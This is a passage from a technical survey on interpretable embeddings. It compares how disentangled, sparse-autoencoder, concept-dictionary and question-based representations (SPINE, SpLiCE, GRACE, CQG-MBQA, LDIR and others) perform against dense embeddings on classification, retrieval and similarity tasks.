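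A harder task gave a more positive result. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) trained 3,600 networks on 360 representations to solve puzzles like those in some intelligence tests. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing. To choose the right image from six options, the network has to work out which factors, such as colour or shape, stay the same along each row.

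For about the first 20,000 training steps, networks with more disentangled representations were clearly more accurate. At 32 new puzzles per step, that is 640,000 puzzles, which is a small number only relative to the full training run. By 100,000 steps, the correlation between disentanglement and accuracy was no longer strong, and how well the image could be reconstructed from the representation mattered more. This fits the theoretical result that restrictions can help when data are scarce, although here disentanglement brought no clear disadvantage later.

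The puzzles may suit disentangled representations unusually well. Two disentanglement scores best predicted success, and both test whether one can tell which factor has stayed fixed across a set of images. The puzzles require much the same skill. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeats the experiment with representations learned with limited supervision, and again the benefit appears only with fewer examples.

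Eastwood and colleagues later separated disentanglement from ease of use. They compared 30 representations of photographs of a robot arm on 14 artificial tasks. Their explicitness score, which is high when a simple predictor can recover the factors, correlated with performance at 0.96 for linear probes and 0.88 for random forests. Disentanglement was much more weakly related to the performance of linear probes. Size may explain part of the explicitness result, because the representations had either 10 or 50 dimensions and larger ones tend to be more explicit.

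Eastwood and colleagues also mixed the true factors so that every dimension contained a little of each. As with rotation, disentanglement was very low (0.13), but a linear probe could still recover the factors almost perfectly.

Separating the factors better did not make a representation much worse either. On the same photographs, a standard variational autoencoder scored 0.15 for disentanglement, and a version with a stronger penalty scored 0.46. Informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.96 and explicitness rose from 0.71 to 0.74, but both differences are small enough to be noise. These photographs vary in only seven known factors, however, and both representations had ten dimensions, which is enough to represent each of those factors without superposition.

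## Converting trained embeddings into sparse ones

Converting a trained embedding into a sparse one isolates the effect of interpretability better than comparing different trained models, which differ in too many other ways. Researchers keep the model fixed and recode its output into a sparser form that people can read more easily. They then run the same tasks on the original embedding and on either the sparse code or a dense vector rebuilt from it. Because the model and its training data stay the same, a change in performance comes from the conversion.

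Most conversions describe an embedding as a weighted sum of directions from a fixed set, called the dictionary. They can lose information because the dictionary lacks a concept, because they allow too few active dimensions, or because they get the weights wrong. Suppose a photograph's embedding is 0.8 × bird + 0.5 × water + 0.3 × dusk, where the three directions have length 1 and are at right angles:

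| Fault | Rebuilt embedding | Squared error, as a share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| No entry for water | 0.8 bird + 0.3 dusk | 26% |
| Only two active dimensions | 0.8 bird + 0.5 water | 9% |
| Wrong weight for bird | 0.6 bird + 0.5 water + 0.3 dusk | 4% |

A classifier that sorts photographs by time of day would work as well as before in the first case but fail in the second, even though the first has the larger reconstruction error. Reconstruction error therefore doesn't reliably predict downstream performance.

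### SPINE and SPOWV

SPINE, the method that Subramanian and colleagues published in 2017, is an early example. Its autoencoder turns 300-dimensional word embeddings into 1,000 values between 0 and 1. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

- The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between the original embeddings and the rebuilt ones.
- The average sparsity loss is Σ max(0, *ρ* − 0.15)², summed over the dimensions, where *ρ* is a dimension's average value across all words. It penalises dimensions that are too active overall.
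- The partial sparsity loss is Σ *z*(1 − *z*), summed over a word's values *z* and averaged over words. It is zero only if every value is 0 or 1.

The third term is needed because a low average does not guarantee sparsity. Across four words, the values 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 have the same average as 1, 1, 0, 0, but only the second set contains zeros. Adding this term made the GloVe codes 22% sparser and the word2vec codes 67% sparser at a similar reconstruction loss.

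Subramanian and colleagues compared SPINE with SPOWV, which Faruqui and colleagues had introduced in 2015. SPOWV has no encoder. It searches directly for a dictionary *D* and a non-negative code *a* for each word embedding *x* that minimise

Σ ‖*x* − *aD*‖² + *λ* Σ ‖*a*‖₁ + *τ*‖*D*‖²,

where ‖*a*‖₁ is the sum of the code's values. The middle term favours sparse codes, and the last keeps the dictionary entries from growing. Both methods produced 1,000 dimensions. The first row below gives word intrusion scores, the last gives correlations with human ratings (× 100), and the others give classification accuracy in per cent.

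| | GloVe | SPOWV from GloVe | SPINE from GloVe | word2vec | SPOWV from word2vec | SPINE from word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word intrusion | 22.97 | 28.18 | 68.35 | 26.08 | 41.75 | 74.83 |
| Sentiment | 71.37 | 71.83 | 72.44 | 73.50 | 74.01 | 72.71 |
| Question type | 82.80 | 89.20 | 88.20 | 88.40 | 91.80 | 92.40 |
| Sports news | 95.47 | 95.60 | 96.23 | 92.83 | 95.60 | 93.96 |
| Religion news | 79.35 | 81.72 | 83.40 | 83.12 | 84.79 | 82.56 |
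| Computer news | 71.68 | 77.86 | 77.47 | 72.71 | 81.46 | 74.38 |
| Noun phrase structure | 73.11 | 70.28 | 74.85 | 78.13 | 72.19 | 75.41 |
| Word similarity | 66.82 | 66.77 | 64.77 | 68.42 | 63.73 | 62.79 |

SPINE made the dimensions far more readable. All six classification scores rose for GloVe, while three rose and three fell for word2vec. Word similarity scores fell for both.

Subramanian and colleagues suggest that classification improved because sparse dimensions directly capture the important properties of words. The SPOWV results cast doubt on this, because SPOWV had much less readable dimensions than SPINE but higher average classification accuracy on word2vec (83.3% against 81.9%, with 81.4% for the original embeddings).

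A more likely explanation is the way the tasks combine words. The first five classification tasks average the embeddings of all the words in a text. If two words have values of +1 and −1 on a dense dimension, they average to 0, and the information is lost. A non-negative code can put the two extremes on separate dimensions, so averaging does not cancel them out. The sparse versions beat the originals in 18 of 20 comparisons on these five tasks, but did worse in 7 of 8 on the other two, which do not average. The classification gains therefore probably come from the code being sparse and wider, whether or not people can interpret it.

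Choosing the number of dimensions in SPINE also involved a trade-off. The embeddings became less interpretable with 500 dimensions. With 2,000 or more, they became more interpretable but did much worse on downstream tasks, possibly because each dimension covered fewer words and similar words therefore shared fewer dimensions, as in one-hot coding.

### Keeping only the strongest dimensions

Guillot and colleagues used the truncation described earlier to test how few active dimensions a word needs, keeping between 10 and 250 of its largest values. They truncated SPINE embeddings, SINr embeddings (which assign one dimension to each group of words that often occur together) and, as a control, dense word2vec embeddings. They then measured how well cosine similarities matched human ratings on three sets of word pairs.

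Scores held up with as few as about 50 active dimensions, and SINr's even improved. With ten, all three methods did worse, word2vec most of all. Guillot and colleagues conclude that there is not necessarily a trade-off between interpretability and performance.

The word2vec control weakens that conclusion. Most of its dimensions are unreadable, but its performance also held up after the cut to 50, so holding up does not show that an embedding's dimensions are readable. If an embedding's 300 values follow a bell curve, the 50 largest in absolute terms account for about 59% of its squared length, and the ten largest for only about 21%. Keeping 50 may therefore be enough to leave most similarities roughly in order. The experiment shows that word similarity needs few active dimensions, but not that dimensions can be made readable without lowering performance. Converting word2vec to SPINE had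 already lowered the correlation with human ratings on two of the three datasets in the larger collection of text, for example from 0.72 to 0.65.

Guillot and colleagues also replaced every remaining value with 1. SPINE and SINr lost some accuracy, while word2vec's accuracy collapsed. The readable methods' advantage looks clearer here partly as an artefact of the procedure, which turns both strongly positive and strongly negative word2vec values into 1. Without truncation, every word would have the same word2vec embedding.

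### Sparse autoencoders on language models

Recent work mostly converts the representations inside large language models, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAEs help with 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page. They used the activations of the model Gemma-2-9B at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each text:

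1. Convert the activations with an SAE that has between 16,000 and one million dimensions.
2. Keep the 16 or 128 dimensions whose average values differ most between "yes" and "no" training examples.
3. Train a logistic regression on these dimensions.
4. Compare it with five kinds of classifier trained on the original activations.

For each task, the method that did best on validation data was scored on separate test data, once with the SAE classifiers among the candidates and once without. The SAE classifiers did best on validation data for 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score.

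Kantamneni and colleagues expected readable dimensions to help most in difficult conditions, but found no meaningful benefit when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. The SAE classifiers were also often less robust to changed inputs. One dimension scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English texts, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored only 0.64 on French translations of those texts because it did not respond to the French phrase.

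The test also discards all but 16 or 128 dimensions, so it does not measure the effect of the conversion alone. Performance improved when the classifier could use more dimensions and when the SAE had more active dimensions, so part of the loss comes from these limits.

#### Later results

Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE features combined from the whole text beat a standard baseline that used only the last token. In a similar comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues found that using the whole text raised the SAE classifiers' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the rate fell to 8.7% when the baseline also used the whole text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that the positive and negative results need not conflict, because the studies also differ in their features, classifiers and baselines.

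Newer SAEs have not clearly closed the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs and found a slight but statistically insignificant upward trend. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beats earlier ones on SAEBench, a common benchmark, but improves only marginally on the 113 tasks.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) helps locate the loss by using artificial activations whose true features are known. It scores detectors by F1, which is high when they find most occurrences of a feature and raise few false alarms. Logistic regressions trained directly on the activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The features were therefore easy to detect in the activations, but the SAE did not give each one a clean dimension. This is a demanding comparison for the SAE, which had to find the features without the labels used to train the regressions.

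High accuracy after conversion does not prove that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found real concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs that kept some of their random starting values came within 3–8% of fully trained ones when classifiers used five dimensions.

### Search engines

Retrieval is a harder test of a conversion because it depends on fine differences in similarity. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained SAEs on 8.8 million passage embeddings from SimLM, a dense retrieval model, then searched with the rebuilt embeddings. They scored the results with MRR@10, the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten.

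An intruder test measured the readability of a dimension. A language model read ten passages, nine that strongly activated the dimension and one that did not, and had to pick out the one that did not. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Average number of active dimensions | MRR@10 | Share of original score | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 0.411 | 100% | – |
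| 32 | 0.328 | 80% | 85.9% |
| 48 | 0.338 | 82% | 82.9% |
| 64 | 0.347 | 84% | 80.8% |
| 128 | 0.371 | 90% | 76.4% |

Within this method, allowing more active dimensions improved the search results but gave people more dimensions to read and made each one less coherent. Converting the embeddings mostly harmed the exact ranking of results. Even with 32 active dimensions, 96.4% of the relevant passages were among the first 1,000 results, compared with 98.6% for the original embeddings.

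Some of the loss came from how the search used the codes. Park, Kim and Ko also built a search engine that compares the active dimensions directly and gives more weight to rare ones. With about 65 active dimensions per passage, it scored 0.368, while embeddings rebuilt from about as many dimensions scored 0.347.

The 32-dimension version lost the most accuracy but gave people useful explanations. People who read descriptions of the active dimensions identified the right passage among ten candidates 94.3% of the time. They also predicted correctly, more than 90% of the time, which of two passages the original model would rank higher.

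#### When a conversion appears to improve performance

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) converted embeddings from three text models into sparse codes for medical search. The codes beat the original embeddings on the training dataset. But besides reconstructing the embeddings, the SAE was also trained to bring 1,400 medical questions closer to their relevant documents.

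They therefore also trained a dense version in the same way, for a fairer comparison. For the model BGE, the original embeddings scored 53.1 on nDCG@10 (here on a scale of 0 to 100) and the dense version scored 61.9. Codes with 128 or 256 active dimensions reached at least 94% of the dense version's score, or about 58. The medical training improved the results, but sparsity removed part of that improvement, a loss that would not have shown up if the sparse codes had been compared only with the original embeddings.

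BGE codes with 256 active dimensions performed as well as the dense version on three datasets from a different kind of source, online question-and-answer sites. Bouchacourt and Brison suggest that sparsity kept the model from overfitting. Their explanation agrees with the theoretical result that a restriction can help when training data are limited.

The codes can also explain ranking mistakes. One query was about which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a class of drug. A passage without the answer ranked above one that contained it, because the wrong passage matched the dimensions for "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" more strongly. The dimension for infant health raised the right passage's score, but not enough to offset the other three.

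### Rewriting CLIP embeddings as concepts

The dimensions of an SAE need names, which may be wrong. For CLIP, one can choose the names first, because its text encoder places words and images in the same space. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, used a dictionary of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in image captions. For each image embedding *z*, their method SpLiCE finds non-negative weights *w* that minimise

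‖*Cw* − *z*‖² + 2*λ*‖*w*‖₁,

where the columns of *C* are the embeddings of the words and phrases. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy somewhat different regions of the space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average from each kind. An image typically ends up with 5 to 20 active concepts. No training is necessary.

Bhalla and colleagues report that SpLiCE keeps much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. On photographs of faces, accuracy fell from 98% to 97% for gender and from 91% to 88% for glasses. But the rebuilt embeddings were not very close to the originals, and often no closer than embeddings rebuilt from a dictionary of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to information in CLIP's embeddings that is unrelated to the image's content, though some of that information may be meaningful but missing from the dictionary.

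Concepts missing from the dictionary can reduce accuracy, as they do on ImageNet. Many ImageNet classes are animals that one or two common words cannot describe, such as "red-breasted merganser". Accuracy rose considerably when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the dictionary. This confirms that the missing concepts were the cause, but adding them also adapts a general-purpose dictionary to a particular test.

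#### GRACE

GRACE, from Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, learns one conversion for all images instead of solving a separate problem for each. It works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the image and every concept in the dictionary.
2. Multiply each similarity by a learned factor between 0 and 1, which suppresses irrelevant concepts and near-synonyms.
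3. Turn the results into weights that add up to 1, most of them close to zero.
4. Add up the concept embeddings with these weights and rotate the sum into the region of the image embeddings.

Training encourages each rebuilt embedding to be closer to its own original than to any other, and similarities between images to stay the same, but it does not require an exact reconstruction. Other loss terms encourage the weights to be sparse and images of the same category to have similar concepts.

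Peirone and colleagues compared GRACE with SpLiCE and with EXPLAIN-R, which also uses captions written by a separate model. The last two columns give the share of searches on the Flickr30k dataset that ranked a correct match first.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with CLIP's ImageNet predictions | Finding a caption for an image | Finding an image for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.9% | – | 67.2% | 63.6% |
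| SpLiCE | 42.9% | 51.3% | 36.4% | 36.8% |
| EXPLAIN-R | 50.8% | 50.2% | 45.7% | 49.3% |
| GRACE | 48.0% | 60.2% | 48.5% | 42.8% |

All three conversions lost a lot of performance, including on zero-shot classification, so SpLiCE's small losses on the face photographs do not carry over to a test with 1,000 classes. Peirone and colleagues write that GRACE consistently beats the other two on classification, but EXPLAIN-R was more accurate on ImageNet. EXPLAIN-R agreed with CLIP less often, though, and it is not a pure test of converting an embedding, because its captions can contain information that CLIP's embedding lacks. When its developers trained it separately for Flickr30k, it found the right caption 74.5% of the time, more often than CLIP did.

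GRACE did better on videos. On a test of matching a description to one of five clips from different videos, accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 81.4%. On a test of judging how similar two videos are, similarity scores from GRACE's concept weights had an average correlation of 0.56 with human ratings, compared with 0.52 for the original embeddings and 0.42 for the ones GRACE rebuilt. The readable concept weights worked better than the dense embeddings rebuilt from them, as in the search engine that compared active dimensions directly.

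More disentangled concepts did not always give more accurate predictions. When Peirone and colleagues predicted a video's setting from the concept weights alone, GRACE scored 53.4 for disentanglement and SpLiCE scored 8.9. But SpLiCE had the higher mean average precision, at 86.1 compared with 72.5 for GRACE.

#### CEDAR

Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, take a different approach with CEDAR, which adds no dimensions. Like Varimax, it rotates the embedding, and the rotation loses nothing. To get a short description, CEDAR then keeps only the *k* largest coordinates. Training looks for the rotation *U* that minimises the average of

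‖*z* − (*U*⁻¹Π*ₖ*(*U*(*z* − *b*)) + *b*)‖₁,

where *b* is the average embedding and Π*ₖ* sets all but the *k* largest coordinates to zero. CEDAR names each axis after the word whose CLIP embedding is closest to it.

Kubaty and colleagues compared CEDAR, which had 768 dimensions, with four SAEs that had 6,144. They adjusted each method to leave the same share of the embeddings' variance unexplained. With 25% unexplained, CEDAR needed an average of 11.5 active dimensions and the best SAE needed 4.2. With 35% unexplained, CEDAR needed 2.7 and the best SAE needed 1.6. CEDAR's classification results were close to those of the better SAEs.

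In two small studies with 22 and 23 participants, people preferred CEDAR's concepts to those of one of the SAEs. Each study used only eight images.

Kubaty and colleagues' comparison only partly supports their interpretation that embeddings are hard to read mainly because their axes point the wrong way, not because they have too few dimensions. The best SAE needed fewer active dimensions at every reported error level, so extra width helped. CEDAR's short descriptions also leave out at least a quarter of the variance, and the omitted part may include concepts that share directions with others.

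### Telling the sources of loss apart

One can measure how much a limit on active dimensions reduces performance by relaxing the limit and keeping the method the same. In the search experiment by Park, Kim and Ko, raising the limit from 32 to 128 active dimensions removed about half of the performance loss. The other half could come from the limit of 128, missing dictionary entries or wrong weights.

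Changing the dictionary can help with missing concepts. Peirone and colleagues cut GRACE's video dictionary from 2,139 concepts to 343, choosing a subset that covered most of the variation in the full set. The correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.56 to 0.51, and to 0.42 with only 79 concepts. Many of the concepts were redundant, but not all. Combining entries can also make up for a missing concept. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a direction that means "a red apple". If the dictionary has only "red" and "apple", the nearest single entry loses half of the meaning, while a weighted sum of the two can keep both halves. This doesn't help with a merganser if no combination of words in the dictionary distinguishes it from other ducks.

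A larger dictionary makes it harder to find the right weights. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *DB-KSVD*, cite a mathematical guarantee that standard algorithms can recover the correct *k* active entries if

*k* < ½(1 + 1/*μ*),

where *μ* is the highest cosine similarity between any two entries. With 4,096 entries in 2,304 dimensions, *μ* is at least about 0.014, so the guarantee covers at most 36 active entries. If two entries are near-synonyms with a similarity of 0.9, it covers only one. Algorithms often succeed beyond this limit, but a dictionary full of near-synonyms can give several descriptions that fit an embedding almost equally well.

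Better reconstruction does not always improve performance. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) fine-tunes an existing SAE to reconstruct activations more accurately with about the same number of active dimensions. Average accuracy on eight classification tasks barely changed (93.71% against 93.69%). Methods with the same reconstruction error can also perform differently. In the CEDAR comparison at 25% unexplained variance, a classifier's prediction error (cross-entropy) ranged from 1.95 to 2.46 across methods. Uniform guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 6.9.

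### Why a loss counts against the conversion

If a conversion matched the original embedding on every task and people could read its dimensions, it would prove that a readable embedding of that quality exists. A worse result would not rule one out, because it tests only one method with one dictionary and one limit on active dimensions. In the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, for example, the true features would form a readable embedding, but the SAEs did not fully recover it.

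Valentin and colleagues tested whether a very different method would fail in the same way as SAEs, which would be stronger evidence of a general limit. They used DB-KSVD, which doesn't train an encoder but alternates between finding the best weights for a fixed dictionary and improving the dictionary for fixed weights. On text embeddings, it performed about as well as SAEs on most measures. On image embeddings from DINOv2, it explained slightly more of the variance than SAEs (81.7% against 79.4%) but did worse when a classifier could use only one dimension (89.3% against 93.2%). They suggest that both methods may be close to the theoretical limit.

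But both methods assume that an embedding is a sum of a few fixed directions, so they may share a limit that a different kind of conversion would not have. They also start from a model that was not trained to be readable. Such a model may rely on properties that no person can name, and it may have discarded nameable ones that another model would have kept. No conversion can recover discarded properties. To show that no readable embedding could match the dense one, researchers would also have to show that this holds for models trained to be readable from the start, such as the sparse version of CLIP that Qin and colleagues compare with SAEs.

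## Text embeddings built from named questions and reference texts

After a trained embedding is converted, someone still has to work out what each new dimension means. An alternative is to choose the meanings first, as questions, reference texts or words, and then compute a value for each. Every dimension then has a readable label, but its value may not match the label.

### Asking a language model

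The most direct method is QA-Emb, from *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024). A language model answers every yes/no question, so adapting the embedding to a task mainly means choosing suitable questions.

Benara and colleagues designed QA-Emb for neuroscience. They used brain scans of three people who each listened to more than 20 hours of stories. GPT-4 proposed 674 questions, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?", and smaller language models answered them for each run of ten words. A linear regression then predicted brain activity from the answers.

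The predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the measured activity. This was 26% better than an established readable baseline with 985 features, and 5% better than dense embeddings from BERT, an older language model. It was 7% worse than the best embeddings from the newer LLaMA models. For one participant, 29 questions did better than the full 985-feature baseline.

The regression also gave some evidence that the questions measured what they were meant to measure. The question about physical settings had large weights in brain areas that earlier research had linked to places.

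QA-Emb did much worse at retrieval. On a small search test with 5,210 documents, Benara and colleagues used 2,000 questions and learned a weight for each. QA-Emb had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.45, compared with 0.77 for BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula. Combining the two gave 0.80, so the questions added a little information beyond keyword matching.

Using fewer questions sometimes improved the embeddings and left people less to read. For four sets of texts, Benara and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick the relevant questions from a list of 100. It kept about 26 on average, and the score for how well the embeddings separated the classes doubled from 0.095 to 0.191.

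### Questions that separate groups of texts

Asking a language model every question is expensive. Sun and colleagues estimate that answering 10,000 questions about the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, a search dataset, would cost $244,551 even with a cheap model. Their alternative, CQG-MBQA, costs about $41. It works as follows:

1. Embed 6.8 million texts with a dense model called AnglE and sort them into 5,000 clusters.
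2. For each cluster, show GPT-4o-mini 6 texts from the cluster, 18 from neighbouring clusters and 18 from elsewhere. Ask for ten questions whose answer is "yes" only for the texts from the cluster.
3. Test each question on five texts from the cluster and five from outside. Its quality is the share of "yes" answers inside minus the share outside.
4. Keep up to four of the best questions per cluster and drop near-duplicates. This leaves 9,614 questions.
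5. Have GPT-4o-mini answer each question for 1,000 texts, and train a small classifier to predict those answers from AnglE's embeddings. AnglE itself stays frozen.
6. For a new text, compute AnglE's embedding and run all the classifiers. Record a 1 wherever the predicted probability of "yes" exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the second step with a cluster about whales and dolphins. "Does it live in water?" also fits sharks, and "Is it a mammal?" also fits giraffes, but "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" fits only the whales and dolphins. A question that got "yes" for all five texts inside the cluster and one of the five outside would have a quality of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

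Sun and colleagues also built QAEmb-MBQA to test whether this way of writing questions helps. It uses the same kind of classifiers, but its questions come from a general prompt modelled on QA-Emb. The table gives average scores and cognitive load, which is the average number of "yes" answers that two texts share. Bag of tokens counts words and parts of words.

| Method | Similarity | Cognitive load | Clustering | Retrieval |
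|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of tokens | 56.22 | 6 | 10.61 | 23.95 |
| QAEmb-MBQA | 65.20 | 1,467 | 29.02 | 17.03 |
| CQG-MBQA | 77.60 | 449 | 35.48 | 30.30 |
| BM25 | – | – | – | 47.97 |
| AnglE (dense) | 85.93 | – | 42.11 | 60.00 |
| OpenAI (dense) | 82.31 | – | 43.07 | 62.14 |

CQG-MBQA beats QAEmb-MBQA on every task and gives people less than a third as much to read. Many of QAEmb-MBQA's general questions get a "yes" for most texts, which gives people more to read without helping to tell texts apart. Better questions can therefore improve both readability and performance.

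With a fixed set of questions, a stricter threshold for a "yes" still lowers both the load and the similarity score. In later experiments by Oda and colleagues, this trade-off began only above a threshold of about 0.3, where performance peaked, so raising a lower threshold to 0.3 reduced the load and improved the score.

Using fewer questions lowers similarity scores surprisingly little. Wang, Shen and Huang (2025) estimate in *LDIR*, from Sun and colleagues' graphs, that 1,000 questions would score 75.24 with a load of 43, which is 2.4 points below the original score with a tenth of the original load.

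#### Where the loss comes from

AnglE is the fairest dense model to compare with CQG-MBQA, because CQG-MBQA's classifiers take only AnglE's embedding as input. By the data processing inequality, their answers cannot contain information about the text that the embedding lacks. CQG-MBQA is therefore another way to convert a dense embedding, but its dimensions have names from the start. It keeps 90% of AnglE's similarity score and 84% of its clustering score, but only 51% of its retrieval score.

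The loss does not come simply from using 0s and 1s. Suppose one drew 9,614 random planes through the origin of AnglE's space and recorded which side of each plane an embedding lies on. Two embeddings at an angle *θ* fall on the same side of a random plane with probability

1 − *θ*/π,

so the share of matching bits gives an estimate of the angle, with a typical error of less than one degree. This meaningless code would preserve AnglE's similarity rankings almost perfectly. CQG-MBQA's lower score must come from other limits, such as questions that miss useful distinctions, wrong answers or the rarity of "yes".

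### Words as dimensions

BM25 is easier to interpret than CQG-MBQA and much better at retrieval. It scores a document by the query words it contains, adding more for rare words and progressively less for each repetition, so a user can see which words produced the match. On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, BM25 scored 68.70, close to AnglE's 74.07 and far above CQG-MBQA's 32.80.

Bag of tokens also has a dimension for each word or word part, but it scores only half as high as BM25. Much of the difference probably comes from BM25's weighting, which doesn't make the dimensions harder to understand. A readable method may therefore score poorly because of how it uses its dimensions, not because readability generally lowers performance.

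BM25 fails when the query has "car" and the document has "automobile". Learned sparse retrieval addresses this by training a model to add related words. The best-known method, SPLADE, starts from a model such as BERT that has learned to predict missing words. At each position *i* in a text, the model gives every vocabulary word *t* a score *H*ᵢₜ. The weight of the word for the whole text is

*w*ₜ = maxᵢ log(1 + max(0, *H*ᵢₜ)).

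If "car" has a score of 3 at the position of "automobile" and lower scores elsewhere, its weight is log 4 ≈ 1.39. A query containing "car" can then match the text. Words with negative scores at every position get a weight of zero. Training brings queries closer to relevant documents and penalises words that are active in too many documents. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a text typically has 20 to 200 active words out of about 30,000, and SPLADE combines BM25's fast lookup with dense models' ability to handle synonyms.

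SPLADE's labels are less reliable than BM25's, however. A positive weight in BM25 means the word is in the text, while in SPLADE it means activating the word helped the model during training, so the word may not mean what a reader would expect. For example, "bank" might be active because of a river or a loan.

Researchers are still changing what the dimensions represent. *Rescaling MLM-Head for Neural Sparse Retrieval* (2026) works on the word-prediction step that SPLADE relies on. *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026) replaces vocabulary words with concepts from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). These concepts could cover ideas that have no single word, but someone would have to name them. *Latent Terms* (2026) reports that dense retrieval models already contain word-like vocabularies that can be extracted and used with BM25.

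### Similarity to reference texts

LDIR represents a text by its similarity to each of 200 or 500 reference texts, called anchors. Wang and colleagues choose varied anchors by repeatedly picking the text farthest from those already chosen. Each dimension is the cosine similarity between the text's AnglE embedding and an anchor's. For example, the title of a paper on recognising names in text scores 0.76 against an anchor on the same subject and 0.36 against one on antenna design.

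LDIR with 500 anchors scored 82.82 on similarity, well above CQG-MBQA's 77.60. On six of the seven retrieval datasets in the table above, it averaged 46.68, compared with 43.23 for BM25, 29.97 for CQG-MBQA and 56.19 for AnglE.

We can learn little from these results about the value of readable dimensions. A text's LDIR embedding is *Ax*, where *x* is its AnglE embedding scaled to length 1 and the rows of *A* are the anchors' embeddings, scaled the same way. For AnglE, 1,024 linearly independent anchors would preserve all the information in *x* even if they meant nothing to a reader, as with the random concept directions discussed earlier. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, randomly chosen anchors did about as well as carefully spaced ones once there were 800 of them.

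The dimensions are also hard to interpret, because a reader cannot tell from a similarity of 0.53 what the two texts have in common. *QIME* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note about a lung-cancer patient with chest pain, for which one of the three strongest anchors was a horoscope for people born under the sign of Cancer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that LDIR is somewhat less interpretable than embeddings built from questions.

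Every LDIR dimension is normally active, so a reader would have to consider all 500. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that sets each text's 25 highest values to 1 and the rest to 0. Its load was only 14, but its similarity score fell to 75.87. That score is close to their estimate for CQG-MBQA with 1,000 questions, which has a load of 43. The loads are not really comparable, though, because reading an anchor text takes more effort than reading a question.

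### Senses named after training

In *iBERT*, Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2025) build separable parts into a model and name them afterwards. Each word or word part has eight "sense" vectors, and the model uses context to set how much each contributes. In the simplest version, the embedding averages these contributions over the sentence, so one can subtract a single sense and see what changes. But each sense is still a dense vector, so its individual dimensions remain unreadable.

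Anand and colleagues trained an ordinary BERT on the same data as iBERT, so the comparison is nearly matched, although iBERT has about 14% more parameters. After training on examples of writing styles, one version of iBERT scored 38.3% on a style-recognition test, compared with 31.6% for BERT. It did slightly worse than BERT at judging whether two short texts had the same author (58.2 against 60.6, where guessing would give 50).

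When the only training labels were authors' identities, iBERT scored 7.4% on a test of separating opposite styles, while BERT scored 27.5%. Anand and colleagues suggest that BERT used topic as a clue to style. If so, iBERT's structure may have kept it from using this shortcut.

The names fit some senses better than others. Removing the sense associated with misspellings and missing capitals reduced the distance between texts with and without these traits by 66%, while removing the one associated with determiners and certainty reduced the corresponding distance by only 7%.

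### General questions as a summary of specific ones

Even with good questions, hundreds of shared answers are too many to read. CQG-MBQA's average of 449 shared answers would take 37 minutes to read at five seconds each. Oda and colleagues therefore arrange the questions in four levels. They sort the texts into 40 clusters and repeatedly split each cluster into five, then write questions for every cluster as Sun and colleagues did. The retrieval scores use the six datasets above.

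| | Questions | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 213 | 66.94 | 26.27 | 6.39 |
| Level 2 | 861 | 74.28 | 32.61 | 16.71 |
| Level 3 | 3,462 | 78.77 | 36.93 | 27.29 |
| Level 4 | 13,914 | 79.27 | 38.04 | 31.62 |
| AnglE (dense) | – | 85.93 | 42.11 | 56.19 |

Going from the third level to the fourth quadruples the number of questions but raises the similarity score by only half a point. The retrieval score rises by more than four points but is still far below that of AnglE, whose embeddings the method uses.

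The deeper levels have more questions, and those questions are more specific. To separate the two effects, Oda and colleagues compared equal numbers of questions from different levels on the similarity task. At a threshold of 0.3, specificity made little difference. At 0.7, general questions tended to do better, because the answer to specific ones was almost always "no". On this task, the deeper levels' advantage comes mainly from having more questions.

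Oda and colleagues replace specific questions with general ones only in the explanation, so performance doesn't change. To choose the replacements, they turn each question into a statement and use a language-inference model to find the statement from the level above that most probably follows from it. If two texts both get a "yes" to the question of whether they are about a genus or species of flies, the reader may see only that both are about insects.

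#### Is the summary faithful?

The summary is accurate only if the general statement follows from the specific one. For many pairs of levels, the inference model rated this as more likely than not for over 67% of questions, so up to a third may have no clear connection. The 67% figure may itself be too high, because the same model was used to choose the replacements.

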